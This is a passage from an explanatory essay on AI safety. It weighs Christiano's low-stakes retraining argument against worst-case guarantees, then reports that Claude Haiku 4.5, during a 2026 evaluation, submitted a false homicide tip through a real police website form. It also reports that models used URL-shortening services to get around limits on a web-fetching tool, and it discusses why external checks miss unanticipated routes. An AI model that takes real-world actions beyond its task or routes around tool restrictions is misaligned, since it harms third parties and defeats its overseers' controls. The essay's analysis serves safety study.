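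This argument also covers changes in the mix of prompts, which can invalidate a certificate. When the inputs change, the system performs badly until training on the new data corrects it, and the losses in the meantime are small because each decision has low stakes. The mathematical result behind the bound applies to a simpler class of problems than training neural networks. Christiano expects something similar to hold for networks, partly because any failure to find the best model would also affect the aligned system used for comparison. One reader's later review of the post calls the low-stakes problem mostly solved but concedes that there is no formal proof.

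A situation can be unsafe even when each decision has low stakes. Christiano warns that conditions could deteriorate through thousands of small changes that people don't understand. Retraining corrects only the mistakes that the training objective penalises, so the low-stakes argument depends on having a good objective.

Christiano has also argued for worst-case guarantees. A powerful system might cause irreversible damage before anyone can retrain it, so it must never fail too badly, even on unfamiliar inputs or with small probability. This requirement is easier to meet if it covers only failures in which the system competently pursues the wrong goal. Ordinary incompetence can still do serious harm, but it probably can't be eliminated entirely.

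Searching for failures and training on them cannot by itself provide such a guarantee. Suppose the $N$th failure takes $2^N$ seconds to find. The 20th takes 12 days and the 30th takes 34 years, but a deployment with 1,000 times the test's running time would reach about ten more failures than the test. Formal verification could in principle cover every input, but it is very hard for large networks and would first require a precise definition of catastrophe. Inspecting a model's internal workings might reveal failures that testing misses, though perhaps not all of them.

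The two positions are compatible because they apply to situations with different stakes. The disagreement that matters in practice is whether a given system can do serious damage faster than its developers can notice and correct it.

### When one action is the harm

AI agents make that question harder because they act directly on the world. In July 2026, Anthropic was testing Claude Haiku 4.5 by having it invent and carry out tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model used its form to submit a false tip. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form on a real website among four kinds of unintended behaviour, and says the cases had minimal real-world impact. Police found that the site had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it,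 according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes a single harmful submission, which would barely change an average over all the pages in the test. A filter that looks only at text would probably have passed it too. The article quotes the message as beginning "I may have information regarding this case", which would be harmless in a story but is harmful on a police form. A cost model for agents therefore has to score the action together with its destination.

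The test's instructions prohibited purchases, new accounts and destructive submissions, but did not rule out submitting forms. A program outside the model that blocked every form submission would have prevented this harm with certainty, though it would also have blocked useful submissions. Such a check covers only the routes its designers anticipated. The same Anthropic report describes models using URL-shortening services to get around limits on a web-fetching tool. An agent that looks for another route whenever one is blocked resembles a user who retries. If each of ten independent routes has a 1% chance of getting past the controls, the chance that at least one succeeds is 9.6%.

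The slow response also matters for the low-stakes argument, which assumes that training can correct mistakes quickly. The model submitted the tip on July 18, and Fortune reports that police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.
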